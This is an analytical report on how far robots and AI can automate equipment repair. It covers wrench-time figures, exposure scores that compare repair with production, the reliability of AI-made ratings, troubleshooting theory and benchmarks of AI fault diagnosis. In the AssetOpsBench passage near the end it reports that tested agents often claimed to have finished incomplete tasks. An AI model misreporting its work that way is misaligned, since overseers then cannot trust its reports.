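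Consultants and vendors who sell ways to raise wrench time have a reason to prefer low estimates of it. Smith says well-run shops reach 55 to 65 percent. If so, a plant that went from 30 to 55 percent by planning better could do about 1.8 times as much repair with the same technicians.

GPAllied's breakdown of a technician's time, published in Equipment World, gives a rough idea of how much time software could save. The last column is a judgement that assumes there is no robot to carry anything.

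| Activity | Share of time | Could software remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on work | 29% | No, apart from any diagnosis |
| Getting parts and materials | 23% | Partly, by ordering them in advance |
| Waiting | 17% | Partly, by better scheduling |
| Travel | 17% | Partly, by avoiding second trips |
| Searching for information | 7% | Mostly |
| Administration | 7% | Mostly |

Suppose hands-on work takes a share *h* of the shift and software eliminates everything else. The hours needed for the same repairs then fall by a factor of

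$$\frac{1}{h}$$

With *h* at 30 percent, the reduction is 3.3-fold. A machine that now needs ten hours of technicians' time a year would need three, and the same workforce could look after 3.3 times as many machines, which is less than two doublings. Estimates of wrench time range from 18 to 50 percent, so the maximum reduction could be anywhere from 5.6-fold to twofold.

Real savings would be smaller, since people need breaks and somebody has to bring the part to the machine. If software eliminated all the searching and administration in GPAllied's breakdown, and half of the waiting, travel and fetching of parts, 57.5 percent of the original hours would remain, a 1.7-fold reduction.

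However, none of these breakdowns separates diagnosis from physical repair. The *Maintenance Planning and Scheduling Handbook* counts any work at the job site as wrench time, so a technician puzzling over an error code there is counted as doing hands-on work. If diagnosis took up a third of the 30 percent and AI could do it instantly, only 20 percent of the original hours would be left, and the maximum reduction would rise to fivefold. For a fault like the shorted dicorotron, which took four hours to find and one new part to fix, the maximum would be far higher. The remaining hours would be physical work, which only robots or easier-to-repair machines could reduce.

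## Scores of how exposed repair and production jobs are to robots and AI

Studies of technicians look closely at a few workplaces. Economists use exposure scores to compare repair with production across a whole economy. Two research teams published robot exposure scores in autumn 2026, and their findings on repair seem to conflict. One team scored repair jobs almost the same as production jobs. The other found that robots can already do most physical work but very little general repair.

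### Building an exposure score

Exposure scores usually start from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and abilities that each occupation involves. Researchers list what a technology can do, judge how closely each item matches each task or ability in the database, and average the results for each occupation. A high score means that the technology's capabilities overlap heavily with the job's tasks or abilities. It does not predict job losses, because the technology may cost too much or may make workers more productive without replacing them.

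In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne produced an early and much-cited set of scores estimating how likely computers were to take over each US occupation. The O*NET ratings they used included finger dexterity and how often a job puts people in cramped spaces, both of which matter in repair. In 2019 Michael Webb compared the wording of robot patents with O*NET's task descriptions, so a job scored highly if its tasks resembled those described in the patents. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, object that patents reflect the robots of past decades, mostly programmed machines for repetitive factory work. A score based on patents might show that production suited those robots better than repair did, but not whether the difference would last.

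### Matching robot capabilities to human abilities

Sartor and colleagues wanted to score how exposed jobs are to the robots that developers are now trying to build, which would cope with unfamiliar objects and places. They used a language model to extract robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents, then condensed these into 16, including grasping, moving over terrain, using tools and sensing force. O*NET rates every occupation on 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity and hearing sensitivity.

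That makes 832 pairs of a robot capability and a human ability. A second language model rated how closely each pair was related, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for strongly related. It did so 20 times per pair, five times each from the viewpoint of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. The researchers averaged the 20 ratings and divided by four, which gives a relatedness $X_{ca}$ between 0 and 1 for capability *c* and ability *a*. They then added up the 16 capabilities for each ability:

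$$R_a = \sum_{c=1}^{16} X_{ca}$$

An occupation's raw score is the average of these sums, weighted by how much the occupation needs each ability:

$$\text{raw score}_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a\, w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}, \qquad w_{oa} = \frac{IM_{oa}}{5} \times \frac{LV_{oa}}{7}$$

*IM* is O*NET's rating of how important the ability is in the occupation, from 1 to 5, and *LV* is its rating of the level required, from 0 to 7.

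Consider an imaginary repair job that needs only three abilities. Manual dexterity has a relatedness sum of 7.00. Problem sensitivity, which means noticing that something is wrong or about to go wrong, has 7.80. Written comprehension has only 1.06. If the job needs the first two at importance 4 and level 3.5, each has a weight of 0.4. If it needs written comprehension at importance 3 and the same level, the weight is 0.3. The raw score is then

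$$\frac{7.00 \times 0.4 + 7.80 \times 0.4 + 1.06 \times 0.3}{0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3} \approx 5.67$$

Suppose the technician also has to hear when a bearing is failing. Hearing sensitivity has a sum of 1.55, and adding it with a weight of 0.3 lowers the score to about 4.79. Few of the 16 robot capabilities have much to do with hearing, so a job that depends on it looks less exposed.

Finally, the researchers subtracted the average across all 774 occupations from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation. A score of +1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average occupation. It does not correspond to any percentage of tasks.

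The table gives the average scores for some of the 22 groups of jobs. The last column shows exposure to language AI, using a score that Edward Felten and colleagues built in a similar way from AI applications and O*NET abilities.

| Group of jobs | Robot exposure | Language AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | +1.07 | −0.96 |
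| Transportation and material moving | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | +0.92 | −0.84 |
| Architecture and engineering | −0.24 | +0.82 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | +1.45 |

Production jobs rank fourth and repair jobs fifth in exposure to robots, with scores 0.06 standard deviations apart. Scores for individual occupations range from −2.38 to +2.11, so the gap is just over 1 percent of the full range.

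It is also smaller than the changes that come from altering the method. When Sartor and colleagues repeated the ratings with a different language model, the two sets of occupation scores had a correlation of 0.98. That sounds almost perfect, but for two standardised scores with correlation *r*, the typical difference is

$$\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

which is 0.2 standard deviations when *r* is 0.98. Averages over a whole group of jobs are steadier than single occupations, because some of the differences cancel. Even so, a gap of 0.06 is too small to rank production above repair.

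Repair and production may tie because the score mostly reflects how physical a job is, rather than because robots will be able to do repair as easily as production. In one of their own checks, the researchers replaced the 832 relatedness ratings with a score of one for each of O*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities and zero for every other ability. The resulting ranking of occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. Mechanics and assembly workers both work with their hands, and the score includes little else that could distinguish them.

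The capabilities that ought to separate repair from production hardly affect the ranking. One of the 16, "complex object manipulation", covers soft objects and highly uncertain environments, so it comes closest to the problem of hidden state. Removing it moved the average occupation by 0.7 percentile points. Removing touch and force sensing, which a technician relies on to tell whether a bolt is about to snap, moved the average occupation by 0.4 points, the least of any capability. Removing all four manipulation capabilities together moved it by 11.6 points, but repair and production jobs both need manipulation.

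The formula also adds up capabilities as though each were useful alone. A technician freeing a seized connector has to see it, feel how far it will give and reason about what is holding it, all at once. If a robot had two of those three capabilities, the formula would count both, but the robot might still be unable to do the job. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their index cannot represent tasks that need several capabilities together.

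The scores are meant as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. The language model was told to assume that the robot already had each capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and the performance of present-day robots. The bound can be loose. Sewing machine operators rank second of the 774 occupations and people who sew by hand rank third, though sewing is one of the production jobs that have resisted automation.

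### Rating what robots have demonstrated

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, starts from tasks instead of abilities. It rates how well robots can perform each job's tasks today, counting only autonomous robots, not teleoperated ones. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did much of the rating.

최 (2026) reported on a Korean news site, in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, that the study covered about 19,000 tasks in some 900 US occupations. The researchers gave each physical task one of four grades, based on where a robot could do it. The lowest grade is for tasks robots cannot do anywhere. The second is for tasks they can do only in a setting designed for robots, such as an assembly line. The third is for tasks they can do in a fairly orderly place that people also use, such as a warehouse, and the highest is for tasks they can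 do in unpredictable surroundings, such as a street. The researchers then combined the grades for each occupation, weighting each task by how much time workers spend on it.

Physical tasks take up 46 percent of US working hours, and robots can do 74 percent of that work in at least one of the settings, which comes to 34 percent of all working hours. Robots can do most of this work only in limited settings, so the share they could take over in the places where people do it now is far lower.

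Driving and warehouse jobs scored high. Nursing and general repair scored low, and Anthropic reports that today's robots can do little of this work even in highly controlled environments. Physical work that robots cannot do anywhere makes up about 12 percent of working hours (46 percent minus 34 percent), and much of general repair must fall within that 12 percent.

The result complicates the argument that repair is hard to automate because it happens in uncontrolled places. If the surroundings were the whole problem, robots should manage much more repair in a tidy workshop. The low grades could be due to the machine's hidden state, which would remain even in a workshop, or to a lack of dexterity. 최 lists the delicate handling of objects among the remaining obstacles, but the grades can't be used to separate the two explanations.

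General repair is also a broad category. A general repairer may patch a wall and fix a pump on the same day, while a technician at a car plant may service a few models of robot arm for years. The low score is therefore stronger evidence about the general repairer than about the technician, whose job would matter more if there were many identical robots.

### Why the two studies differ on repair

The two sets of scores broadly agree. Sartor and colleagues found a rank correlation between them of 0.78 across the 774 occupations and 0.87 across the 22 groups of jobs. On the 332 occupations that all the measures cover, both also correlate with Webb's older patent-based score, at 0.79 for Sartor and colleagues' scores and 0.70 for Anthropic's.

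Their largest disagreements included dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists. These jobs need steady hands and good eyesight, which overlap with many robot capabilities, but robots have demonstrated almost none of the actual work. Dentistry resembles repair in some ways, since each patient has different damage and a slip can destroy what the dentist is trying to save.

The two methods can score the same task differently, as with replacing a faulty motor in a robot arm. The job needs manual dexterity, arm steadiness, close vision and reasoning, and the method of matching capabilities to abilities counts all of them toward the score. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's method requires evidence that a robot can do the task. If a robot could swap the motor only in a specially built cell, the task would get the lowest passing grade. If no robot could do it, the task would get no credit. Spot welding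 scores well on both methods because it draws on physical abilities and robots have done it in factories for decades.

The near-tie between production and repair and the low score for general repair can both be correct, because the near-tie is based on the abilities the work requires and the low score on what robots have done with those abilities so far. The demonstrated tasks are much better evidence of whether repair is harder to automate today. The ability scores are of more limited use, but they give no reason to think that repair needs a human ability that roboticists aren't working on.

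Demonstrations have their own bias, however, because developers show what they hope to sell, and a robot that packs boxes has a larger market than one that replaces the brake on a particular arm. A task may lack a demonstration because nobody has tried it. According to Nakamura (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, an article for the Japanese technology site WirelessWire, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff reduced this problem by sometimes inferring a robot's ability from examples of similar work. Such inference is easier for production, where placing one part is much like placing another, than for a repair that may go differently each time. It can also overstate a robot's ability if the similar task leaves out the difficult part.

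### The cost of robots and the rate of progress

Robots can do far more than they can do cheaply. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3 percent of job tasks. The estimate compares the yearly cost of a worker with the yearly cost of a robot system that would do the same amount of work. Nakamura explains that the robot system's cost includes purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision.

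Packing is among the few jobs where robots compete on price, and 최 reports that they can do 97 percent of its tasks. Welding is more typical. A robot with a camera and AI can make the weld, but the job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking the finished work. Automating those tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing people. Repairs also involve many such tasks.

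If robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, as they have in the past, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to take 40 years to reach 10 percent. By then prices would have fallen by about 70 percent, because

$$0.97^{40} \approx 0.30$$

The forecast of 40 years depends almost entirely on how fast prices are assumed to fall. If they dropped by 22 percent a year, the same 70 percent fall would take about five years. The welding system's fivefold cost disadvantage would take 53 years to disappear if all its costs fell by 3 percent a year, but just over seven years if they fell by 20 percent a year. 최 reports that a further 20 percent cut in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share to only 0.8 percent of working hours.

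In an industrial explosion, the assumed 3 percent decline would no longer hold, and the maintenance costs included in the estimate could also fall. Those costs are based on people repairing the robots, so cheaper repair would make robots more competitive, including for repair work. The present figure of 0.3 percent therefore helps explain why few plants have bought robots for varied work, but it is poor evidence of a permanent limit. Nakamura notes that the study holds wages and job contents fixed and also includes a scenario in which progress accelerates.

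Legate-Yang and Massenkoff made a separate estimate of how fast robots gain new abilities. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work that they previously could not. The percentage applies to the work that remains, so if a share *U* is out of reach now, the share left after *t* years is

$$U \times 0.98^{t}$$

Robots cannot yet do 26 percent of physical work. If that share shrank by about 2 percent a year, it would fall to about 21 percent after ten years and take 34 years to halve. At the same rate, robots that can do none of a repair job today would be able to do 18 percent of it in a decade.

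This trend is an average over all physical work, and progress in repair could be slower or faster. The grading system also credits a robot with a task once it can do it in a highly controlled setting, which may be years before it can do it on a factory floor. For most of the period the trend covers, however, engineers had to program each movement. If robots that learn from examples can transfer a skill from one machine to another, the trend will underestimate them. The exposure studies cannot settle this, because they summarise existing technology.

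Anthropic compared its scores with changes in wages and employment over the previous 50 years. Jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in both than other jobs. This suggests that the scores measure real exposure, though other changes, such as competition from imports, may have affected the same jobs.

### Language models and repair jobs

Repair jobs appear to have little exposure to language models. Installation and repair score −0.84 on the measure built by Felten and colleagues, again close to production, at −0.80. Only construction, building maintenance and farming score lower. Across the 22 groups, those more exposed to language AI tend strongly to be less exposed to robots, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

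The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts occupations into four levels, from low to very high. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, explains that the accompanying dataset draws on five outside measures, two of which come from records of how people use AI systems. Plumbers are near the bottom of several exposure rankings. In Nordqvist's view, software can take over the paperwork and planning in such jobs long before robots can do the physical work.

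A low average can conceal a large effect on one part of a job. Matthias Mertens and colleagues tested language models by asking people with experience of an occupation to judge AI responses to its tasks. Sartor and colleagues used the results to calculate, for each group of jobs,

$$\text{share completed} = \text{share of tasks suited to the AI} \times \text{share of responses that workers accept}$$

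In legal jobs, for example, 85 percent of tasks were suitable and workers accepted 49.8 percent of responses, so the models could complete about 42 percent of all tasks without human edits. This share ranged from 12 percent in construction and extraction to 52 percent in computer and mathematical jobs.

Almost all of that range came from the share of suitable tasks, which differed fivefold between groups, while the acceptance rate stayed between 49.8 and 69.0 percent in every group. Language models completed few construction tasks because few could be done in text, and they did not perform much worse on the ones that could. The same is probably true of repair. A mechanic's job can have a low exposure score even if a language model is very good at diagnosis, which took up almost all the labour in the dicorotron repair.

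The test results also lag behind current technology. They combine responses from 41 models released between 2023 and 2025. Workers accepted about 60 percent of all responses but roughly 70 percent of those from the best models of late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

Anthropic estimates that robots and language models could do tasks that make up about 80 percent of working time. The remaining tasks are either highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack. The estimate adds up tasks that different machines could do separately, so it does not show that a language model and a robot could complete a repair together, with the model finding the fault and the robot fixing it.

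Exposure scores predict use imperfectly, even for software, which costs little to copy. In earlier work on the labour market, Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory speed up or perform 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but found that use of Claude covered only 33 percent. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American workers, found that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the differences in use between occupations. In most occupations where generative AI was used, fewer than half of the workers used it. People with nearly identical jobs made different choices, and a score for the whole job cannot predict those differences.

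### How far to trust ratings made by AI

Both robot studies relied on language models for thousands of judgements. Experts would have taken far longer and might also have disagreed with one another. Researchers can test the quality of the models' judgements.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared ratings by AI judges with worker evaluations that Mertens and colleagues had collected. The data contained 45,796 ratings of AI-written responses to workplace tasks, on a scale of 1 to 9, where 7 means good enough to use without edits. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 versions of AI judges against workers' ratings of 4,501 responses. The versions differed in the underlying model or in how the researchers had prompted or trained it.

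They illustrate the difference between order and level with an imaginary worker who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A judge that scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has the order exactly right, but the worker accepts three of the five and the judge accepts none.

The real judges made large errors of this kind. Workers accepted 61.1 percent of the responses, while individual judges accepted between 3.0 and 97.9 percent of the same responses. Most judges were harsher than the workers, but some were more lenient, so no single correction would have fixed them all.

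The judges were better at ranking responses, but they still often disagreed with the workers. When a worker preferred one of two responses to the same task, the best judge agreed about 66 percent of the time and the median judge about 63 percent, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. A simple statistical model based only on which words a response contained reached 64 percent after training on the workers' ratings.

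The test measured how well AI judges ordered responses to the same task, so it also did not show that they can rank occupations. When Lyu and Thompson averaged the scores for each occupation, agreement with workers was weak, and one change of method that improved the ordering of responses worsened agreement about occupations. Part of the problem was that the workers' own averages were noisy, since only one person had rated each response.

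Sartor and colleagues checked robot scores more closely by asking seven people to rate 50 of their 832 pairs. The human and AI averages had a rank correlation of 0.81, and people gave the higher rating for 82 percent of the pairs. Again, the AI scores put the pairs in roughly the right order but were usually too low. With only seven raters, this is a rough indication.

Scores that are too high or too low overall have little effect on the comparison of production with repair in the ability scores, because standardising removes any shift that all occupations share. Such errors matter much more for claims such as "robots can do 74 percent of physical work", which depend on where the rater draws the line between can and cannot. The true figure could be well below 74 percent if Claude was slightly too generous about tasks near that line, or well above it if Claude was slightly too strict. Lyu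 and Thompson tested judgements of text, not of robots, so their results do not show which way the error would go.

The difference between the scores for warehouse work and general repair is more reliable than either score alone. An error that raised or lowered both scores equally would not change their order. The order would be wrong only if the rater scored one kind of work too high and the other too low, which could happen if the published record contains many videos of robots moving boxes and few of robots attempting repairs.

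### What O*NET leaves out

Better ratings would not fill gaps in the O*NET database. Researchers at Stanford University interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and listed their tasks in detail. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that 79 of the tasks had no counterpart in O*NET, an average of 13 per occupation. The researchers found that a fuller task list can change estimates of exposure to AI.

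Official task lists for repair jobs are likely to have such gaps. A list that reduced the work of Xerox's copier technicians to testing and replacing parts would omit the conversations that helped them find faults, and would make the job look easier to automate than it was. Missing tasks can also make a job look less exposed than it is, for example if the list leaves out report writing, which a language model could do.

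O*NET also describes occupations, not machines, so its ratings for a mechanic do not reflect whether the equipment is 5 years old or 50, how many different models there are, or whether earlier repairers wrote down what they changed. These facts determine how much of the work repeats. A mechanic in a century-old paper mill and one who maintains 500 identical new robots could have the same job title and therefore the same exposure score, although the second job would be much easier to automate.

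The database includes some physical conditions, such as the rating for cramped spaces that Frey and Osborne used. But a cramped space in a new machine is in a known position, and engineers can design a tool to reach it. Corrosion and undocumented changes are harder to plan for, and no rating of human abilities measures them.

Task descriptions that combine diagnosis with physical repair are also hard to score. Suppose a mechanic's task is to find and fix faults in hydraulic pumps, and that AI can find the fault but no robot can fix it. A single yes or no for the whole task would be wrong about one of those two parts. An index built from human abilities avoids that choice by ignoring how the parts of the task fit together.

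An occupation's average score does not show which hours a machine would save. Robots are best at moving things around in orderly places, which is also part of a technician's shift. If delivery robots brought every part and software did all the searching and paperwork, the hours in GPAllied's breakdown would fall by 37 percent, even with no robots doing repairs.

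## Tests of AI at diagnosing faults

Task lists often treat finding a fault and fixing it as one job, so exposure scores cannot show which is harder to automate. Researchers can test diagnosis separately, because much of it is working out which faults fit the evidence and what to check next. They had the basic mathematics for this by the mid-1990s, but it was harder to give a program the knowledge it needed about each machine.

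### Working out which parts could be broken

A program can diagnose faults by matching symptoms to a list of known faults, but it will miss any fault that nobody has listed. In 1987 Raymond Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, published an alternative called model-based diagnosis, in which the program reasons from a description of how the machine should work. Reiter defined a diagnosis as a set of parts Δ, with no unnecessary members, for which

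$$SD \cup OBS \cup \{AB(c): c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg AB(c): c \notin \Delta\}$$

contains no contradiction. *SD* describes how the machine behaves when its parts work, *OBS* is what the technician has observed, and *AB(c)* means that part *c* is abnormal. In other words, the symptoms make sense if the parts in Δ are broken and all the others are fine.

Suppose one drive unit powers two joints of a robot arm, each through its own cable and motor, and neither joint moves. If the drive, the first cable and the first motor all worked, the first joint would move, so at least one of those three is broken. Likewise, at least one of the drive, the second cable and the second motor is broken. A broken drive alone would explain both symptoms. Otherwise, each joint must have a broken cable or motor, which gives four possible pairs of faults and five possible diagnoses in total. If each part independently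 has a 1 percent chance of being broken, the probability that the drive is broken is about 96 percent.

De Kleer and Williams also showed how to choose the next measurement. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of diagnosis *i*, and chose the measurement expected to reduce it most. If one of eight connectors in a row is broken and all are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. Measuring the voltage halfway along rules out four connectors and removes one bit, so three such measurements find the fault. Measuring just after the first connector removes only 0.54 bits on average, because it will probably rule out just that one.

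The method can only identify causes that its model includes. To explain the pale copies in Orr's study of Xerox technicians, a model of the copier would have needed to include the toner's electrical polarity.

### Deciding what to check first

The most informative check may also be the slowest. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) presents a method that accounts for costs and applies it to printing, photocopier feeders, cars and gas turbines. In the simplest version, the technician divides the probability that each part is at fault by the cost of checking it, then checks the parts in order from the highest ratio to the lowest.

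*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, which Breese and Heckerman published in 1996, sets out assumptions under which this order is the best possible. In the simplest case, exactly one part is broken, the technician can check each part and repair it if it is faulty, and the cost of each step does not depend on earlier steps. The expected cost of the whole repair is then

$$\sum_i \left[\left(1-\sum_{j<i} p_j\right) C_i^{o} + p_i\, C_i^{r}\right]$$

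where $p_i$ is the probability that part *i* is the broken one, $C_i^o$ is the cost of checking it and $C_i^r$ is the cost of repairing it. The term in round brackets is the probability that the technician gets as far as part *i* without having found the fault.

Here is an invented example of an arm with three suspect parts:

| Part | Probability of being the fault | Minutes to check | Probability per minute |
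|---|---|---|---|
| Cable connector | 30% | 10 | 3.0% |
| Brake | 20% | 20 | 1.0% |
| Motor | 50% | 60 | 0.8% |

The rule puts the connector first, then the brake, then the motor. The expected checking time is

$$10 + 0.7 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 60 = 54 \text{ minutes}$$

Checking the motor first, since it is the part most likely to be faulty, and then the connector and the brake would take 69 minutes on average. The expected repair time is the same either way, because the technician repairs the same part.

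The rule works because it puts any two neighbouring parts in the sequence, *a* and *b*, in the order with the lower expected cost. If *q* is the probability that the technician is still looking for the fault on reaching this pair, checking *a* first costs $qC_a + (q-p_a)C_b$ on average, and checking *b* first costs $qC_b + (q-p_b)C_a$. The first sum is smaller whenever $p_a/C_a$ is greater than $p_b/C_b$. If a sequence breaks the rule, swapping two neighbours that are out of order therefore lowers its expected cost.

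The assumption that each check takes a fixed time often fails for real machines. Suppose the brake and the motor sit behind the same cover, and removing it takes up 15 minutes of each check. Once the cover is off for the brake, checking the motor takes only 45 minutes, and the expected total falls from 54 minutes to 46.5. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) extends the theory to such cases by accounting separately for opening and closing part of a machine.

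A test that repairs nothing can also save time. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) explains that Heckerman and colleagues compared working on the parts immediately with running one test first, and repeated the comparison after each result. If a five-minute electrical test could show for certain whether the motor was faulty, the expected time in the original example would fall from 54 minutes to 44, even if the technician still spent an hour confirming a bad motor.

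### Expert systems

All these methods need a list of possible faults, and the troubleshooting rule also needs their probabilities. In the early 1980s General Electric tried to record such knowledge from David Smith, a veteran locomotive troubleshooter close to retirement. Engineers turned what he knew into hundreds of if-then rules for a program called DELTA, which prompted mechanics for symptoms, suggested checks and could show drawings and video of the repair.

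Expert systems could solve problems that their rules covered, as Xerox's technicians found in the 1990s. Few lasted, largely because specialists had to write and test new rules whenever a manufacturer changed a machine. Language models acquire much engineering knowledge from their training text, so nobody has to enter it rule by rule.

### Questions about faults and repairs

Multiple-choice tests measure how much of this knowledge the models have. For *FailureSensorIQ*, an IBM-led project, Constantinides, Patel and colleagues (2025) turned tables from ISO documents into 8,296 questions about ten kinds of industrial equipment. A typical question is which sensor would give early warning of a particular failure. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate model on the questions with a single right answer, at 60.4 percent. Three human experts averaged 60.2 percent on a smaller set. But o1's accuracy dropped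 by more than ten percentage points when the researchers reworded the questions and relabelled the options, often because it chose wrong answers as well as the right one.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models know what a technician should do after an alarm. Its 6,690 questions were generated from 118 rules written by experts, mostly for heating and cooling equipment in buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6 percent, less than a percentage point ahead of two other models. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0 percent on a sample of 40 questions. The correct answers came from one set of rules and the practitioners could not look at a machine, so the scores do not show that the model is a better technician. They suggest that models know more about unfamiliar equipment than many of the people who might have to repair it.

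A model can know which action usually goes with an alarm without understanding the alarm. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in some of the conditions, so that "above" became "below", and added "none of the above" as an option. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action, which was now wrong, 63 percent of the time. A technician who followed that advice could spend an hour looking for a blocked valve that the readings had already ruled out.

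Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, collected 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data, and hired specialists to write reference answers. GPT-5.4 did best of the six models tested, with a combined score of 0.84 out of 1 on data recovery in English. Its mistakes included recommending risky disk-repair software before copying the drive, and overlooking the electrical tests needed to find damage on a phone's circuit board. Three other models scored below 0.25 for safety on phone repairs.

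Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, marked the answers, and its marking may have been biased towards the larger model from the same family. The models also had to answer in a single reply, without asking for a photograph or a voltage reading. Rahman and colleagues suggest that some failures were due to secrecy as well as poor reasoning, because Apple controls much of the software and documentation needed to repair Face ID.

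### Reading a machine's signals

A model that knows how a failing gearbox behaves may still not recognise one from sensor data. *FactoryBench* (Merzouki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 15,000 recordings of real robot arms doing jobs such as picking up parts and driving screws. Many contained deliberate faults, such as a misaligned peg or a missing screw. In the most practical questions, a model received the sensor data and a description of the robot, and had to name the cause of any fault and the steps to fix it, or the setting to correct. Answers earned full, half or no credit.

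GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, scored highest, at 21.5 percent. It earned no credit on 76 percent of troubleshooting questions. It did fairly well on collisions, which cause a sudden change in force, but scored zero on missing screws and unstable mountings. It recognised only 14 percent of normal recordings as normal, so a plant that relied on it would waste a lot of time on false alarms.

The signals contained more information than the models extracted. On easier questions, a robotics expert with ordinary software tools scored 96 percent on what a robot was doing and 98 percent on how it would respond to an event. The best model scored 71 and 66 percent on the same items. Only one expert took part, and that expert took no scored test on naming causes and fixes. The models had to answer those questions without the manufacturer's recovery procedures, which may explain some of their low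 scores. But giving GPT-5.1 a tool for searching the manual and three other tools did not improve its overall result.

AI agents have another way to use such data, which is to write a program that analyses it. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents two hours and data from one set of machines, then ran their programs on machines or operating conditions that the agents had not seen. The 24 datasets covered equipment such as bearings, gearboxes, engines and batteries. Some tasks involved identifying faults, while others involved measuring wear or predicting how long a part would last. The score was

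$$S = 100 \max(0,\ 1 - E/B)$$

where *E* is the error of the agent's program and *B* is the error of a simple baseline. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six models tested in September and October 2026, scored 43.0. If the baseline misidentified 30 percent of faults, for example, a program with that score would misidentify about 17 percent.

That is still a lot of mistakes, and nearly one in ten of Astra's programs did worse than the baseline. But Astra compared well with human work. Chen and colleagues faithfully implemented published methods for four of the datasets, and only 6 of the 30 versions beat Astra's designs. Astra needed an average of 32 minutes per program. Expert systems were held back by the cost of having a specialist work out how to diagnose each new machine. That cost has therefore fallen greatly where suitable data exist.

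The measurements matter a great deal. When the agents had to plan their programs before seeing any, the strongest agent's plans were hardly better than a weaker one's. A single plant may have too few examples of a rare fault to learn from, but a large fleet of identical arms would have plenty if someone recorded what each fault turned out to be.

### Choosing tests and searching records

A technician also has to decide what evidence to collect. McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) tested LLM agents on this in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, using a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. Each agent saw readings from all eight sensors at the start, then had up to ten turns. On each turn it guessed the fault and, if the guess was wrong, took one of four actions, such as refilling the tank, and chose one sensor to read afterwards.

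Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was right 61.1 percent of the time, the best result among 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the fewest turns, an average of 1.74, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 needed 2.26. Guessing at random and eliminating wrong answers would take five. On average, the models found a broken heating element in about 1.5 turns but took more than four to find limescale in the water circuit. Limescale is harder to find because its effect is indirect. It raises resistance to the water, which reduces the flow and leaves less coffee in the cup.

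McCabe and colleagues used entropy to measure how uncertain each model was at the start. In the most uncertain cases the models needed 4.85 turns on average, barely fewer than guessing by elimination would take. A wrong guess in the simulation uses up only one turn, but on a real robot arm it could waste an hour's work and a new motor.

AI agents can diagnose faults very well when software can run every test. In *FaulT-Bench* (2026), agents diagnosed faults in emulated computer networks and scored about 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1 on 80 faults that users had reported accurately. A run took about six minutes. Being able to inspect a network without taking equipment apart surely helps, though network faults may be easier in other ways too.

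Diagnosis in a plant also involves searching old records. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this that IBM's researchers built around four chillers and two air-handling units from a data centre. Its 141 tasks draw on 2.3 million sensor readings, lists of known failures and 4,200 work orders. Some tasks require diagnosis, but others only involve retrieving a reading or forecasting energy use. GPT-4.1 completed 65 percent of the tasks. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 59 to 66 percent when the researchers let its specialist sub-agents ask for clarification. Common errors included claiming to have finished an incomplete task and failing to recover after something went wrong.

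Both of those models date from 2025, and changing how a model gets its data can matter as much as changing the model. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) reorganised the same records into a database of linked facts and had GPT-4 write queries for it. The share of tasks completed rose from 65 percent to 82 or 83 percent. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru make the database, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but a computer plausibly counts work orders more reliably with a query than by reading them.

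Specialist software made an even bigger difference in *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 99 tasks, such as classifying faults and assessing the health of engines. It completed 80.8 percent with tools built for the tasks and 25 percent without them. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order. In a separate test, an agent succeeded 42.7 percent of the time when it had to apply methods for diagnosing bearings to motors, compared with 84.1 percent on familiar equipment. Chen and colleagues cite *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) as evidence that language models do not consistently use diagnostic programs well.

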